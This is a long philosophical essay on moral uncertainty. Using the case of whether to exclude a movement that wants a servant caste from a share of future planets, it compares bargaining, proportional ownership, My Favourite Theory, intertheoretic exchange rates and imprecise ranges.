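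The same thing can happen with exclusion. Suppose people must also decide whether to dismantle the movement's existing towns. Dismantling them is worth 1 on A, and leaving them alone is worth 30 on L. If people consider the two decisions separately, each goes to a lottery, and at a credence of 0.5 in A the movement has an even chance of being excluded. If they consider the decisions together, the solution is to exclude the movement and leave its towns alone, which is worth 10 on A and 30 on L. People should exclude the movement for certain at any credence in A of 0.25 or more. Adding the decision about the towns creates a threshold, even though the towns don't affect how good or bad it would be to give the movement a share.

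Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any choice about which decisions to combine seems arbitrary, unless people combine every decision they will ever make, which is impractical. With a fixed exchange rate, by contrast, people reach the same verdicts whether they combine decisions or make them separately, if both theories treat the decisions as separable.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply with decisionism, the principle that people should count as options whatever plans they are able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of her four plans, so she should consider them together, whereas nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. The principle is sensible for Jenny and gives the right result. But people dividing the long-term future may be able to commit to enormous plans, covering every claimant and thousands of years. Under decisionism, their threshold for excluding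 a movement would depend on how much planning they could manage. A group that could handle only one question at a time would use a lottery, and a more capable group might exclude the same movement at a credence of 0.25.

### Dividing a share or drawing lots

Suppose the movement wants ten planets, and people have a credence of 0.8 in A. If, on both theories, value is proportional to the number of planets, then giving the movement two planets has the same expected value on each theory as giving it a 20 percent chance of all ten. The two policies therefore have the same product, so the formula ranks them equally.

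Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this implausible. Many morally uncertain donors are strongly inclined to split their money between two charities, but few would be just as happy to draw lots and give it all to one. Lloyd is less sure that the lottery is inappropriate. One could defend it by arguing that if many donors drew lots independently, the total would be divided in roughly the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to settle what one uncertain person should do before considering how a population might coordinate. The defence is especially weak when applied to dividing the future, which people may do only once.

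The indifference comes from how the formula treats risk. Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing a credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, the formula favours options that do fairly well on every theory. But each gain is itself an average over the possible outcomes on that theory. A gamble that would end either very well or very badly on both A and L can therefore count as a safe compromise between them, as long as its average is good enough on each.

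In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd objects that the formula also penalises some theories for being averse to risk. Suppose the value of a share on L is proportional to the square root of its size, so that half a share is worth about 71 percent of a full one, while the badness of a share on A is still proportional to its size. At a credence of 0.6 in A, and with the disagreement point at the worst value on each theory, the movement would get 25 percent of what it claimed instead of 40 percent. The formula has the same effect between people, since a cautious negotiator will accept less to be sure of getting something. But it is hard to see why people should give the movement less because its doctrine, or a tolerant theory, values a small share highly.

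Lloyd also points out that the formula requires every theory to rank gambles by their expected value. It doesn't apply if people have any credence in a theory that gives extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes, or in some theories of absolute duties. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this limitation and note that maximizing expected choiceworthiness shares it. So bargaining can't set a threshold if A merely ranks including the movement below excluding it.

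In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Their conclusion in the version published in 2024, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, is that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. But the main objections remain, and the case of Jenny seems the most damaging for anyone who wants a threshold.

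### Ownership in proportion to credence

Lloyd's own proposal replaces the abstract disagreement point with property. We imagine an agent for each moral theory and give it a fraction of the available resources equal to people's credence in the theory. The agents can use their share as they like, or trade and make contracts with one another, and people do whatever the agents do. Lloyd compares this to a market, where people with incompatible aims control their own property and trade only when both sides benefit.

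*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) gives an informal account of a similar approach called internal bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Lloyd and Plant, develop another version called Moral Marketplace Theory. If the agents can't agree on a contract, each spends its own resources, so the disagreement point follows from how people have divided ownership.

This changes the question from whether to exclude the movement to how large a share it gets. At a credence of 0.8 in A, the agent for A controls eight of the ten planets and the agent for L controls two, which go to the movement if the agents have nothing to trade. At a credence of 0.99, the movement would get a tenth of one planet, and it would get nothing only at a credence of 1. People never have to decide how confident they must be before excluding the movement, so they don't need R.

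The drawback is that bargaining methods can't use R even when it is known. If A and L are versions of one liberal outlook on which wrongful exclusion is three times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the movement's share is still 1 − p. Lloyd accepts that multiplying a theory's stakes by a hundred would make no difference, and responds by denying that stakes are comparable across theories. People who think that some comparisons are obvious will find this denial hard to accept.

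On the other hand, when L merely permits people to include the movement, the market is less extreme than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which would require exclusion at any credence in A, however small. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar case, in which common-sense morality permits George to buy a car, but he has some credence in the view that he must give the money to charity. They think it is appropriate for George to give either all the money or only the fraction that matches his credence in the demanding view, because the agent for common-sense morality is indifferent to how its own resources are spent. By the same reasoning, people could either exclude the movement or give it a share of 1 − p.

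The agents can also avoid wasting resources by making contracts. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and the view that it is wrong to have children. If she gave half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects would cancel out. Both agents would do better by giving everything to malaria prevention, so Jane should do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash formula to choose between contracts, but they don't weight it by credence because credence has already determined each agent's share of the resources.

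Lloyd instead uses a rule called Position Maximin, which also works for theories that only rank options. The candidates are all the efficient contracts that are at least as good for each agent as having no contract. An agent's satisfaction with a contract is the fraction of candidates that are no better for that agent. The rule picks the contract that makes the least satisfied agent as satisfied as possible. When two agents bargain over one quantity and want opposite things, the rule picks the midpoint of the acceptable range.

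### When a small share permits an atrocity

Proportional shares are most attractive when a smaller share does proportionally less harm. Plant describes a case where it does not. You have a 40 percent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and a 60 percent credence that it is permissible, and you would enjoy the meat more than a salad. A plate that is part meat and part salad would be a poor compromise, because it would still be much worse than a salad on the first view and hardly better on the second.

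A servant caste raises the same difficulty. Suppose people have a credence of 0.9 in A, so the movement's proportional share is one planet out of ten. On A, founding a servant caste on one planet is a loss of 9, and on all ten a loss of 10. On L, each planet is worth 1. The proportional share therefore causes nine tenths of the possible loss on A for a tenth of the possible gain on L. If a unit of A were worth the same as a unit of L, the expected loss from this share would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9. Giving the movement all ten planets would have the same expected loss, while excluding it would have an expected loss of only 1.

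Contracts might prevent the atrocity. Suppose a planet without servants is worth 0.8 on L and is a loss of only 0.1 on A. The agent for A could offer the movement extra planets if it gave up servitude everywhere. Even two planets without servants would be better for both agents, with a value of 1.6 on L instead of 1 and a loss of 0.2 on A instead of 9.

But the movement would get far more than two. The Nash formula that Kaczmarek and colleagues use would give it all ten planets but no servants, and Position Maximin would give it between five and six. If the movement had never wanted servants, and each of its planets had always been a loss of only 0.1 on A, it would have been left with one. Its readiness to commit an atrocity has therefore multiplied its share. On A, this outcome is still much better than the atrocity, but it is strange to deal with abhorrent value systems by rewarding them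 for giving up their worst plans.

Contracts also can't always prevent the worst uses. Lloyd gives an example with two equally credible theories and 100 units of a resource to spend now, plus a 20 percent chance of 100 more later. The first theory's agent would spend its later units in a way that is, according to the second theory, sixteen times as bad as the alternative is good. The second theory's agent offers to spend its present units as the first agent prefers in return for restraint later. It has nothing else to offer, so under the resulting contract about 25 of the 100 later units still go to the bad use. If the later units arrive, Lloyd thinks people should work out the contract again as though they had always known they would, which raises the figure to about 45.

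A doctrine with only one aim leaves even less room for a deal. If a planet without servants is worth nothing on the movement's doctrine, the agent for A can't prevent the caste by offering more planets. People would then allow a servant caste on one planet while being 90 percent confident that it was an outrage.

They could reply that the choice isn't about dividing a resource. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that proportional division doesn't apply when someone must choose between separate options. Their example is pushing George in front of a trolley to save two strangers. Pushing him only far enough to injure his legs wouldn't partly respect his rights. For such cases they suggest holding a lottery with chances equal to the credences, or doing whatever the lottery makes most likely. With a 10 percent credence in pushing George, he would have a 10 percent chance of being pushed in the lottery.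 One of them finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive.

If the agents for A and L have nothing to trade, the lottery would give the movement a 10 percent chance of all ten planets. Choosing the option most likely to be right would exclude the movement whenever the credence in A was above 0.5, as would an R of 1. The movement's treatment therefore depends on whether exclusion counts as a division of planets or as a choice between separate options, and the two theories differ on this. On L, ten planets are ten times as good as one, whereas on A almost everything depends on whether there is a servant caste at all.

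People could instead divide the planets by credence but forbid anyone to found a servant caste on any of them. This would protect the servants but deny the movement what it most wants. If L is the movement's own doctrine, the ban could be almost as great a loss as exclusion, and people would need to decide how confident in A to be before imposing it.

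## Can exclusion be decided without any exchange rate?

Bargaining methods often turn the choice between excluding and including the movement into a lottery or a fraction of a share. Two simpler rules keep the original choice and need only credences. Under My Favourite Theory, people follow the theory they find most likely. Under My Favourite Option, they choose the option they think most likely to be right. With only theories A and L, both rules exclude the movement when the credence in A is above 0.50 and include it when that credence is below 0.50.

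The two rules can disagree when there are more than two theories. Suppose people have a credence of 0.40 in A, 0.35 in a tolerant theory and 0.25 in the movement's own doctrine. My Favourite Theory excludes the movement, because A is the most likely theory and favours exclusion. My Favourite Option includes it, because the two theories that favour inclusion have a combined credence of 0.60.

### What the simple rules ignore

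Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner who has a credence of 0.6 in a view that favours close family and 0.4 in an impartial view. On the family view, giving the money to relatives is worth 60 and giving it to a malaria charity 40. On the impartial view, the values are 10 and 1,000. Under both rules, the money goes to the relatives, although the charity has an expected choiceworthiness of 424 and the relatives only 40.

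Gustafsson replies that this objection assumes what is in dispute. If the two views have no common scale, nobody can say that the 990 units at stake on one are more than the 20 at stake on the other. But this reply works only if there isn't even a rough exchange rate. The charity comes out ahead unless a unit on the family view is worth more than 33 units on the impartial one, so anyone who could rule that out would know enough to decide.

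Jill's choice between three drugs shows another problem with My Favourite Option. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being the best treatment, while drug A certainly isn't the best, so under this rule Jill should choose B or C and risk killing her patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case to show that people shouldn't always do what is most likely to be objectively right.

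For a moral version, suppose excluding the movement is worth 10 on A and −100 on L, including it is worth −100 on A and 10 on L, and giving it a supervised share is worth 9 on both. With a credence of one half in each theory, the supervised share has the highest expected choiceworthiness at any exchange rate from about 1/109 to 109. It fails both simple rules because it isn't the best option on either theory.

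### Counting theories

The result of My Favourite Theory also depends on how people count theories. Suppose they have a credence of 0.80 that the movement is abhorrent, but split it equally among five theories that disagree about other things, such as how to treat animals, so that each has 0.16. If L has the remaining 0.20, then L is their favourite theory and the movement gets its share.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of one theory only if people are certain that they will never face a decision on which the two disagree. William MacAskill objected with the case of someone who is nearly certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight the badly off should get. This person might give each precise version of prioritarianism less credence than utilitarianism, and would then have to follow utilitarianism even when it conflicted with every version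 of prioritarianism.

Gustafsson thinks the objection fails. If the objection assumes that people should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which can make people's choices form a cycle when they compare options two at a time. If it assumes that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, there is a better principle for counting theories, which people could combine with My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be justified.

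This is a fair defence of the general rule, but it doesn't help much in setting a threshold for exclusion. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, the five theories that condemn the movement count separately because they might one day disagree about animals. Whether 0.80 is enough to exclude the movement would then depend on disagreements unrelated to the movement. A better principle might group the five theories together, but it would still have to be formulated.

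### A plan that is worse on both theories

Gustafsson later turned against My Favourite Theory because of a different problem, which affects every rule that avoids comparing theories. The bold policy was an example of this problem, since it had an expected value of 3.4 on both theories when a compromise would have been worth 4.

Suppose people have a credence of 1/2 in each of A and L, and an inquiry into the ethics of servitude is about to publish its report. The report is equally likely to support either theory, and will raise people's credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + e, where e is below 1/4. If it supports A, people will choose between excluding the movement permanently and giving it a supervised share. If it supports L, they will choose between giving the movement a permanent full share and giving it a supervised one.

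| | Theory A | Theory L |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | 5 | 1 |
| Permanent full share | 1 | 5 |
| Supervised share | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, people will exclude the movement if the report supports A, because 5 is more than 4 on that theory. If the report supports L, they will grant the full share for the same reason.

To find the expected value of this plan on A, we need the probability that the report supports A, given that A is true. This is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A:

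(1/2 + e) × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2 + e.

The expected value of the plan on A is therefore

(1/2 + e) × 5 + (1/2 − e) × 1 = 3 + 4e.

By symmetry, it is also 3 + 4e on L. Choosing a supervised share in either case would be worth 4 on both theories. Because e is below 1/4, 3 + 4e is less than 4.

People who follow My Favourite Theory therefore know, before they read the report, that another plan has a higher expected value whichever theory is true. This criticism needs no exchange rate because it compares the two plans on A and on L separately.

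In Gustafsson's second version, an unrelated random event determines which question people face, which may seem less contrived than having the report do so. Suppose the permanent option is now worth 7 on the theory that favours it and 1 on the other, and a supervised share is worth 6 on both. People following My Favourite Theory take the permanent option only when the theory that favours it is the one the report supports. If A is true, they average 6.5 when the report supports A and 3.5 when it supports L. The plan is then worth 5 + 3e on each theory, which is less than the 6 from a supervised share whenever e is below 1/3.

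### Why other rules have the same problem

In the first version, people always choose between two options, so My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and narrow normalization all follow the more credible theory too. Tarsney's suggestion to follow the most likely class of comparable theories also fails if A and L belong to different classes.

Gustafsson explains why the problem is so general. Without comparisons between theories, people who receive a report supporting A can go only on the fact that two theories disagree and A is slightly more credible. It is hard to see what they could do except follow A. If they do, then by symmetry they must follow L after a report supporting L, and the two choices together make up the worse plan.

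Drawing lots in proportion to credence doesn't solve the problem. If people choose the permanent option with probability 1/2 + e, the expected value of their plan on each theory is 3.5 + e + 4e². When e is 0.1, this is 3.64, which is better than 3.4 but less than 4. This plan, too, falls below 4 whenever e is less than 1/4.

One reply is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it even if it later looks wrong. Before the report, the best plan according to A is to exclude the movement if the report supports A and supervise it otherwise. The best plan according to L is to supervise the movement if the report supports A and grant it a full share otherwise. Neither favours taking the permanent option in both cases, so a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would avoid doing so. But Gustafsson objects that resolute people have to ignore later moral evidence, and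 that a plan made at any one moment shouldn't have such authority over later ones.

People dividing the future might have a suitable moment, such as the adoption of a constitution. That would explain why they kept to the plan but wouldn't help them choose one. At equal credences, My Favourite Theory allows either A's plan or L's, which treat the movement very differently.

The Borda rule and normalization can also avoid the worse plan if people apply them to whole plans formed before the report arrives. The verdict after the report then depends partly on options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

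A more technical reply is that perhaps people should evaluate a plan on A by imagining that A is true while keeping the probability of each report at 1/2. Philosophers call this method imaging. Imaging wouldn't make the criticized plan look any better, since the plan's value on each theory would fall to 3. But we might then reject the principle that people shouldn't follow a plan that is worse on every theory.

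Gustafsson answers by replacing the supervised share with an option worth 2 on the theory the report supports and 6 on the other, and letting the report raise the credence in the theory it supports to 3/4. If the theories really do share a scale, the permanent option has an expected value of 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4 and the alternative has 3, so people should take the permanent option both times. With imaging, that plan is worth 3 on each theory and the opposite plan is worth 4. Imaging would therefore imply that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is wrong even when the comparisons are correct, which is a good reason not to use it here.

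### Behaving as if there were a rate

People who use one exchange rate throughout never choose the worse plan. The table shows what they would do if e were 0.1, depending on how many units of A they think one unit of L is worth.

| Exchange rate | If the report supports A | If the report supports L | Value on A | Value on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Exclude | Supervised share | 4.6 | 2.8 |
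| Between 0.5 and 2 | Supervised share | Supervised share | 4 | 4 |
| Above 2 | Supervised share | Full share | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| No single rate | Exclude | Full share | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Only the last plan is worse than another on both theories. The argument is therefore a reason to have an exchange rate, but not a reason to prefer a rate of 0.1 to 10.

A result about cooperation has a similar consequence. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents in distant parts of a large universe. They have different values and can't communicate, but they reason alike, so each agent's choice is evidence about what the others will choose. Each might therefore pursue a compromise among all their values.

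Treutlein proves that the agents reach the Pareto frontier, where none can gain without another losing, if they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with a positive weight for each. If they use different weights, they don't reach it. The proof assumes that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents, which rules out agents who care about average happiness across the universe. The result for different weights also assumes that the possible trade-offs form a smooth curve.

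The same thing can happen when two councils deal with two movements. Suppose everyone has a credence of one half in each of A and L. Excluding the first movement gains 40 on A and loses 2 on L, while excluding the second gains 20 on A and loses 4 on L. The first council values a unit of L at 50 units of A, so it includes the first movement. The second council values it at 2 units, so it excludes the second. Compared with including both movements, these decisions together gain 20 on A and lose 4 on L. If each council had done the opposite, they would have gained 40 on A and lost only 2 on L, which is better on both theories.

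The councils would have avoided this with any shared rate. They would have excluded both movements at a rate below 5, only the first at a rate between 5 and 20, and neither at a rate above 20. Slightly different rates, such as 8 and 12, would also have done no harm, because both lead to the same yes-or-no decisions.

Treutlein doesn't specify the weights but argues against setting them by normalization. In one example, two agents each get 0 without a deal. Their utilities have equal variance across the four possible outcomes, so variance normalization leaves the units unchanged. The outcome with the highest total is then worth −1 to the first agent and 3 to the second, so the first agent would do better by refusing to cooperate.

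This objection is strong when the parties are agents who can refuse a deal, as the movement's followers might. It is weaker against using normalization for A and L, because a theory can't withdraw from a deal, and acting under moral uncertainty often means accepting a loss on one theory. Treutlein would instead choose an outcome by bargaining and work out the weights from it, so the weights wouldn't be available in time to set a threshold.

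Gustafsson points out that Riedener's theorem doesn't single out a rate either, because many different sets of judgements satisfy its conditions. Gustafsson also doubts that a universal scale of moral value would help. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support it and its amplified versions equally, so any division of credence among them seems arbitrary. We would then have the same problem in choosing credences as we had in choosing a rate. Gustafsson suggests that it may be irrational to be morally uncertain at all, which would avoid the problem, but that doesn't help people who are morally uncertain.

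### Values without theories

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that people could avoid comparing theories by having credences directly about how choiceworthy each option really is. These values are "de dicto", meaning they are picked out by the description "the true choiceworthiness of this option, whatever that is". An option's expected value is the sum of the values it might have, each multiplied by the person's credence that it is the true one.

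*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes hypotheses of this kind in everyday terms. An act might be acceptable but not praiseworthy, wrong but not evil, or monstrous. People define these possibilities in relation to one another, so their relative sizes are part of what they mean.

Suppose people set the value of excluding the movement at 0. They have a credence of 0.3 that including it would be monstrous, which they value at −20, and a credence of 0.3 that it would be wrong but not evil, which they value at −5. They have a credence of 0.4 that it would be good, which they value at 10. Including the movement then has an expected value of −6 − 1.5 + 4 = −3.5, so they should exclude it. If including the movement is wrong, the average loss is 12.5, so R is 10/12.5 = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.44. Their credence that including it is wrong is 0.6, which is above the threshold.

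Aboodi agrees that people can do this calculation once all the hypotheses share a unit, but replies that avoiding theories doesn't justify the unit. The important difference between the two cases about eating fish is that Inti built both hypotheses from one unit and Extani didn't. Inti's comparison would be just as sound if she labelled each hypothesis with the name of a theory.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* answers that people stipulate how these values relate, so they don't have to discover it. But a stipulation only fixes what −20 means. People still need a credence that including the movement is that bad, and another that excluding it would be, say, 1,000 times worse than a minor wrong. Someone in Extani's position has no way to justify such credences.

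### A range of rates

People who can't defend one rate may still be able to rule some out. Suppose they are confident that wrongful exclusion is between 1 and 100 times as bad as wrongful inclusion, so R lies in that range. At every rate in the range, inclusion is better if the credence in A is below 0.50, and exclusion is better if it is above 0.990. Between those credences, the better choice depends on the rate.

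| Range for R | Include below | Exclude above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 0.889 | 0.923 |
| 5 to 20 | 0.833 | 0.952 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| Any positive number | 0 | 1 |

If A and L are completely incomparable, the last row applies and there is no verdict at any credence short of certainty. A range settles more cases only because the people who set it claim to know something about how the two errors compare.

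The range can be narrower than it first seems if the losses from the two errors depend on the same quantity. Suppose both theories value freedom but leave its weight vague, anywhere from 1 to 10. Wrongful inclusion loses twice this weight, and wrongful exclusion loses three times it. If we combine every possible loss on A with every possible loss on L, R ranges from 0.15 to 15, and the threshold from 0.13 to 0.94. But if freedom has the same weight on both theories, R is always 1.5 and the threshold is 0.60. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* similarly argues against combining every way of making one theory precise with every way of making another precise.

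### Deciding inside the range

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several rules for deciding when the values are imprecise. One of the most permissive rules allows any option that is best at some rate in the range, and another allows any option that no single alternative beats at every rate. When there are only two options, both rules permit the same choices. If R lies between 1 and 100 and the credence in A is 0.9, people may either exclude the movement or include it.

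The two versions can differ when there is a third option. Suppose a supervised share is worth 4 on both theories, while exclusion and inclusion are each worth 10 on the theory that favours them and 0 on the other. At a credence of 0.9 in A, supervision beats inclusion only at rates below 6 and exclusion only at rates above 13.5. No rate satisfies both conditions, so supervision is never the best of the three, and the first version forbids it while the second allows it.

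Permissive rules can also lead to the mistake the two councils made. At a rate of 50, including the first movement is best, and at a rate of 2, excluding the second is best. Both rates are in the range, so both choices are permissible, although excluding the first and including the second would be better on both theories. A stricter rule called Caprice prevents this by permitting a series of choices only if a single rate in the range supports all of them. People may start with any rate in the range, but their later choices must fit that rate.

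A cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. For A and L, the rule's verdict depends on how we write the numbers, even though the rule seems suited to a decision with such serious errors. We can score the right choice 10 and the wrong one 0, or the right choice 0 and the wrong one −10. We can also hold either theory's unit fixed while varying the other's.

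| Values on each theory | Unit held fixed | Threshold under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 if right, 0 if wrong | A's | 0.50 |
| 10 if right, 0 if wrong | L's | 0.990 |
| 0 if right, −10 if wrong | A's | 0.990 |
| 0 if right, −10 if wrong | L's | 0.50 |

These changes would make no difference at any single exchange rate, but here they move the threshold from one end of the range to the other. People would therefore need a reason to prefer one way of writing the numbers before calling either verdict cautious.

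Mixed rules give some weight to the lowest expected value and the rest to the highest, so choosing the weight is the same as choosing an exchange rate. With the numbers in the first row, a weight of 0.9 on the lowest gives an R of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 and a threshold of 0.916. A weight of 0.5 gives an R of 50.5 and a threshold of 0.981.

People could also accept that there is no verdict inside the range. They would then have no permission to exclude the movement at a credence of 0.6, as they would if either choice were permissible. But they would have a reason to choose something reversible, such as holding the share in reserve, if they can. The limits of the range then become very important. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* warns against including a rate merely because people can't rule it out, since one extra rate can change which acts are permissible. If somebody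 adds the possibility that R is 1,000, the upper limit rises from 0.990 to 0.999, and people with a credence of 0.995 in A no longer have a case for exclusion.

### Setting the ratio by vote

A group could choose a rate through a political procedure, as legislators set speed limits. Gustafsson's argument gives this some support, since even an arbitrary rate protects people who keep to it. A public rate would also meet Tribe's demand for a standard fixed in advance.

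They should vote on the exchange rate between the theories. A single threshold for every decision ignores how the stakes vary, though it would be simpler and criminal courts use something like it. Suppose people adopt a threshold of 0.90, and an inquiry is equally likely to change their credence in A from 0.90 to 0.95 or to 0.85. If their credence rises, they will decide whether to close the movement's school, which would gain 1 on A and lose 6 on L. If it falls, they will decide whether to let the movement found a town, which would gain 1 on L and lose 3 on A. Under the uniform threshold, they will close the school in the first case and allow the town in the second. The expected loss is about 0.89 on A and 0.75 on L, whereas leaving the school open and refusing the town would lose nothing on either.

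They also have to use the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove that adjusting credences separately for each action can lead people to choose an action that every theory ranks below another. Such adjustments can seem sensible, for instance when people trust a theory less because it relies on forecasts that are hard to make.

Their example is a firefighting robot that can enter one of two rooms. The left room is worth 1 on one theory and 4 on another, and the right room is worth 0 and 3, so both theories favour the left. After adjustment, the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 when judging the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 when judging the right. The left room then scores 2.2 and the right room 2.61.

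Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. They think it may be acceptable, but that seems doubtful for exclusion. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's values, which doesn't change how the rooms compare under that theory, the left room wins 1 to 0. A group that adjusted its credences this way would need to compare the theories' absolute levels as well as their units, so an agreed exchange rate would no longer be enough.

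A vote also can't show that the chosen rate is correct, and Gustafsson's protection lasts only while the rate stays the same. If one generation votes for a rate of 50 and the next for a rate of 2, they can repeat the two councils' mistake. A generation that thought the previous rate was arbitrary would have a reason to reconsider it.

The group must also decide who votes. The movement's followers would gain from a high rate, and anyone who would receive part of the movement's share would gain from a low one. Barring both might leave nobody to vote, and barring only the followers would be circular, like barring their doctrine's delegates from the moral parliament.
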